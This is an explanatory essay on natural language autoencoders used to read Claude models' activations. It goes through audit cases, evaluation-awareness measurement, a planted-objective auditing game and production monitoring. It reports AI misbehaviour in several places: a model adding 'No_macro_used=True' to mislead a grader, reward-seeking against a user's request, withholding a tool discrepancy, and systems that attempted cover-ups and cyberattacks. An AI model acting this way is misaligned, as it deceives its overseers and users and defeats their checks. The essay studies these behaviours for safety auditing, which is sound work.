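The autoencoder was most useful in a case where Claude unexpectedly answered in Russian. A distressed user had written in English and mentioned vodka, but the autoencoder's explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers then examined five conversations in which Claude switched languages, each to a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned the language Claude was about to use well before it answered, and they hardly mentioned any others.

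The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign-language prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A model trained on these would learn to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. They would have to retrain the model without them to prove that they caused the behaviour, but the explanation is a good one, and the autoencoder's output led the researchers to it. They might have found the same fault without reading any activations, by searching for training examples whose prompt and answer were in different languages.

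In another case, the user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem by running code, and the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude read the problem, and they outweighed the feature for the tool's 92.

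The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. That seems plausible, but the attribution graph tests only the arithmetic, so it doesn't independently support this reading.

### Editing an explanation to test it

A third case came from the audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. One of its training tasks prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader.

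To find out whether such thoughts affect what a model does, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a simpler task. The user asked for a random odd number, but the hidden instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then:

1. Took the explanation $z$ of the activation at the end of the formula.
2. Replaced "reward" with "penalty" throughout to get an edited explanation, $z'$.
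3. Ran both through the reconstructor $R$ and subtracted one result from the other, $\Delta = R(z') - R(z)$.
4. Added this difference to the original activation, with $\alpha$ setting the strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

This edit made Opus give odd numbers more often, and it had a larger effect than a random vector did. The edit didn't replace any word for odd or even numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word in the answer.

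An earlier experiment had that weakness. When Opus wrote a couplet about a hungry animal, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words. This made Opus end the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

The experiment with odd numbers is therefore the best evidence that an explanation can describe something the model uses, but the case is artificial and fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus chose even numbers, and the behaviour didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public API.

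### Unspoken beliefs about being tested

Safety tests are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. In one Anthropic test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion. But an explanation of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

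Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how common this was by reading explanations of 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses. A response counted as showing awareness if even one of the 50 explanations referred to a test. The rate was 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten Claude never voiced any suspicion.

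These rates depend heavily on the rule for counting. Suppose 0.6% of explanations refer to a test, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of 50 does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{50} \approx 0.26$$

So a rate of 26% could come from a small fraction of the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the figures are suitable for comparing evaluations but not for estimating how strongly Claude believes it is being tested.

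The method also misses suspicions that Claude states openly. In the blackmail test, the autoencoder detected awareness less often than a reader of Claude's own words did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But even the explanations of tokens right next to a written suspicion showed no sign of it. An auditor therefore can't treat explanations that show no suspicion as evidence that a model suspected nothing.

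Since nobody can observe what Claude believes, the researchers changed things that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the measure moved with them:

- They compared evaluations with real use. In a control sample of 50 real coding sessions, the measure flagged only two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- They steered Claude along a direction for being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
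- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the changes were small enough to be chance.

The results agree, but each has a weakness. If researchers add a direction for "this is a test" to the activations, a verbaliser that then mentions a test may only be repeating what they inserted. Subtracting the direction gives stronger evidence, because it suggests that the original mentions depended on information already in the activations.

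The rewritten prompts don't show whether Claude suspects a test or only recognises a question's format, because rewriting removes both the familiar style and any reason for suspicion. The researchers' grader counted the phrase "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness of being tested. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and Claude could recognise their style without concluding that someone is testing it, since a student might paste in the same question.

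All three checks concern whether Claude encodes something about being tested. They don't show that this influenced its decision not to blackmail the engineer. To find that out, researchers would have to reduce Claude's suspicion that it was being tested and count how often its decision changed.

### What a reader could work out from the conversation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also scored explanations on five tests where they could say in advance what an activation should encode. The explanations could reveal user traits that the context implied, such as gender or occupation. This matters for bias because a model that has inferred a user's gender could treat the user differently without mentioning the inference.

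Scores improved during training, sometimes only a little. On one of the five tests, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

A model could pass these tests without any access to activations. If a user mentions being pregnant and having homework to mark, any reader can guess that the user is a woman who teaches. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full conversation would probably score highly on all five tests. They say they use the tests only to compare one autoencoder with another, not to show that the method reveals something other methods can't.

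A stronger reply is that the verbaliser receives only a single activation, not the conversation, so if it regularly identifies a user as a female teacher, that information must have come through the activation. This is reasonable evidence that the model encodes gender, but showing that the model uses gender would take an experiment like the one with odd numbers. A researcher could change "woman" to "man" in the explanation, steer the model with the difference and see whether its advice changes.

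The objection is weaker against the audit's findings. Few readers of an English message would have guessed that the model would answer in Russian, and Claude's written reasoning in the blackmail test contained no sign of suspicion. For cases like these, the researchers think an unprompted description is better evidence than an oracle's answer. Asking an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian already suggests the answer.

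Their own attempts to train oracles illustrate the danger. Simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about Claude's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it invented a story about memorable brand names.

### The planted objective without the documents

The researchers returned to the modified Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic's auditing game because it gave them a case with a known answer. Every winning team in that game had relied on the training documents.

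This time, the auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It won if it showed that the target knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Anthropic reports that the agent won between 12% and 15% of the time with the autoencoder and no training data. Without the autoencoder, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the autoencoder on the answer and found explanations that described the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases.

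A success rate of 12% to 15% is more useful than it sounds, because an agent can easily repeat an audit. However, someone would then have to pick out the right report from many wrong ones.

Two choices made the task easier than a real audit. The researchers read activations from the layer where earlier work had located features for the planted biases. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read, and at a later layer the explanations often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules from an earlier version of the task to give credit for evidence from the target's internals. This change is fair because the old rules favoured evidence from the training data, but it helps the new tool.

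The autoencoder helped agents connect odd habits to their cause, but agents that had it didn't find significantly more of the habits. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, they did well by searching alone, and the autoencoder didn't improve their results.

The winning explanations may also have come from the verbaliser's earlier training rather than from the activations. The researchers left the invented documents out of the autoencoder's training, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the target, which had already learned their contents. Given an activation from a recipe with chocolate, the verbaliser might therefore produce the phrase "reward model biases" even if the activation encodes only chocolate.

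The result from the later layer is some evidence against this. The verbaliser there had presumably started with the same memories but didn't mention reward models, so the content of the activation must matter. A direct test would be to give the verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku writing the same recipe. If it still mentioned reward models, it would be describing its own knowledge rather than the activation. This difference matters to anyone who wants to know what drove a particular answer, but it may not matter to an auditor who only wants to discover the objective, since the knowledge is in the model either way.

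### Whether Claude favours itself

None of these case studies concerns a preference for Claude's own answers or for Anthropic. Chae and colleagues offer behavioural evidence, based on the scores Claude Opus 4.7 gave, that the model favours selections labelled as its own.

An autoencoder could add to that evidence. A researcher could have Claude choose between its own answer and a rival's, use the autoencoder to read the activations just before each vote, and count how often its explanations mention that one of the answers is Claude's. The researcher would also have to replace Claude's answer with another model's equally bad one, as Roytburg and colleagues did, to see whether the mentions depend on authorship or only on a familiar style. Finally, the researcher would change "my own answer" to "another model's answer" in the explanations and steer Claude with the resulting difference in activations.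 If this reversed Claude's undeserved votes for itself but not the deserved ones, it would be evidence that Claude uses what the explanations describe and that the edit is specific.

### How two laboratories judge their tools

By December 2026, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey gives two main reasons for this kind of work. First, newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, AI systems, including Claude, have launched cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and its written reasoning may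 not show this.

Anthropic's team doesn't yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, perhaps because in May the autoencoders made false claims and missed suspicions that Claude had put in writing. Autoencoders might also miss information that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular input).

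The autoencoders also required a lot of compute. Each one writes about 500 tokens per activation, so running one over a whole transcript became impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Linear probes need much less compute, but someone has to decide in advance what they should detect.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already become more sceptical of complicated methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and seven teammates wrote that they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious attempts, including their own, to reverse-engineer models. They said most existing techniques struggle with large models working through long tasks, which is the behaviour that now matters. They recommended choosing a task with a measurable result, such as finding the hidden goal of a deliberately modified model, and designing a new method only if simpler ones (prompting, probes,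 steering and reading the model's reasoning) have failed.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports this advice with an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic studied whether an earlier Claude Sonnet model recognised that it was being tested, simple steering worked better than complex methods.

Natural language autoencoders have a mixed record by this standard. They beat the other tools at finding the planted objective without training data. But as a starting point for training activation oracles, they were often no better than a model trained to reproduce the words just before an activation, which is a simpler method and takes less compute.

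The simplest way to learn whether Claude suspected it was being tested would be to ask it after each evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility and give two reasons to prefer the autoencoder. Claude might notice clues when asked that it had missed while responding, and a deceptive model might lie. Those are good reasons not to rely on Claude's answers alone. But without a comparison between those answers and the autoencoder's results, it isn't clear how much of what the autoencoder found in Opus 4.6 the model would have disclosed if asked.
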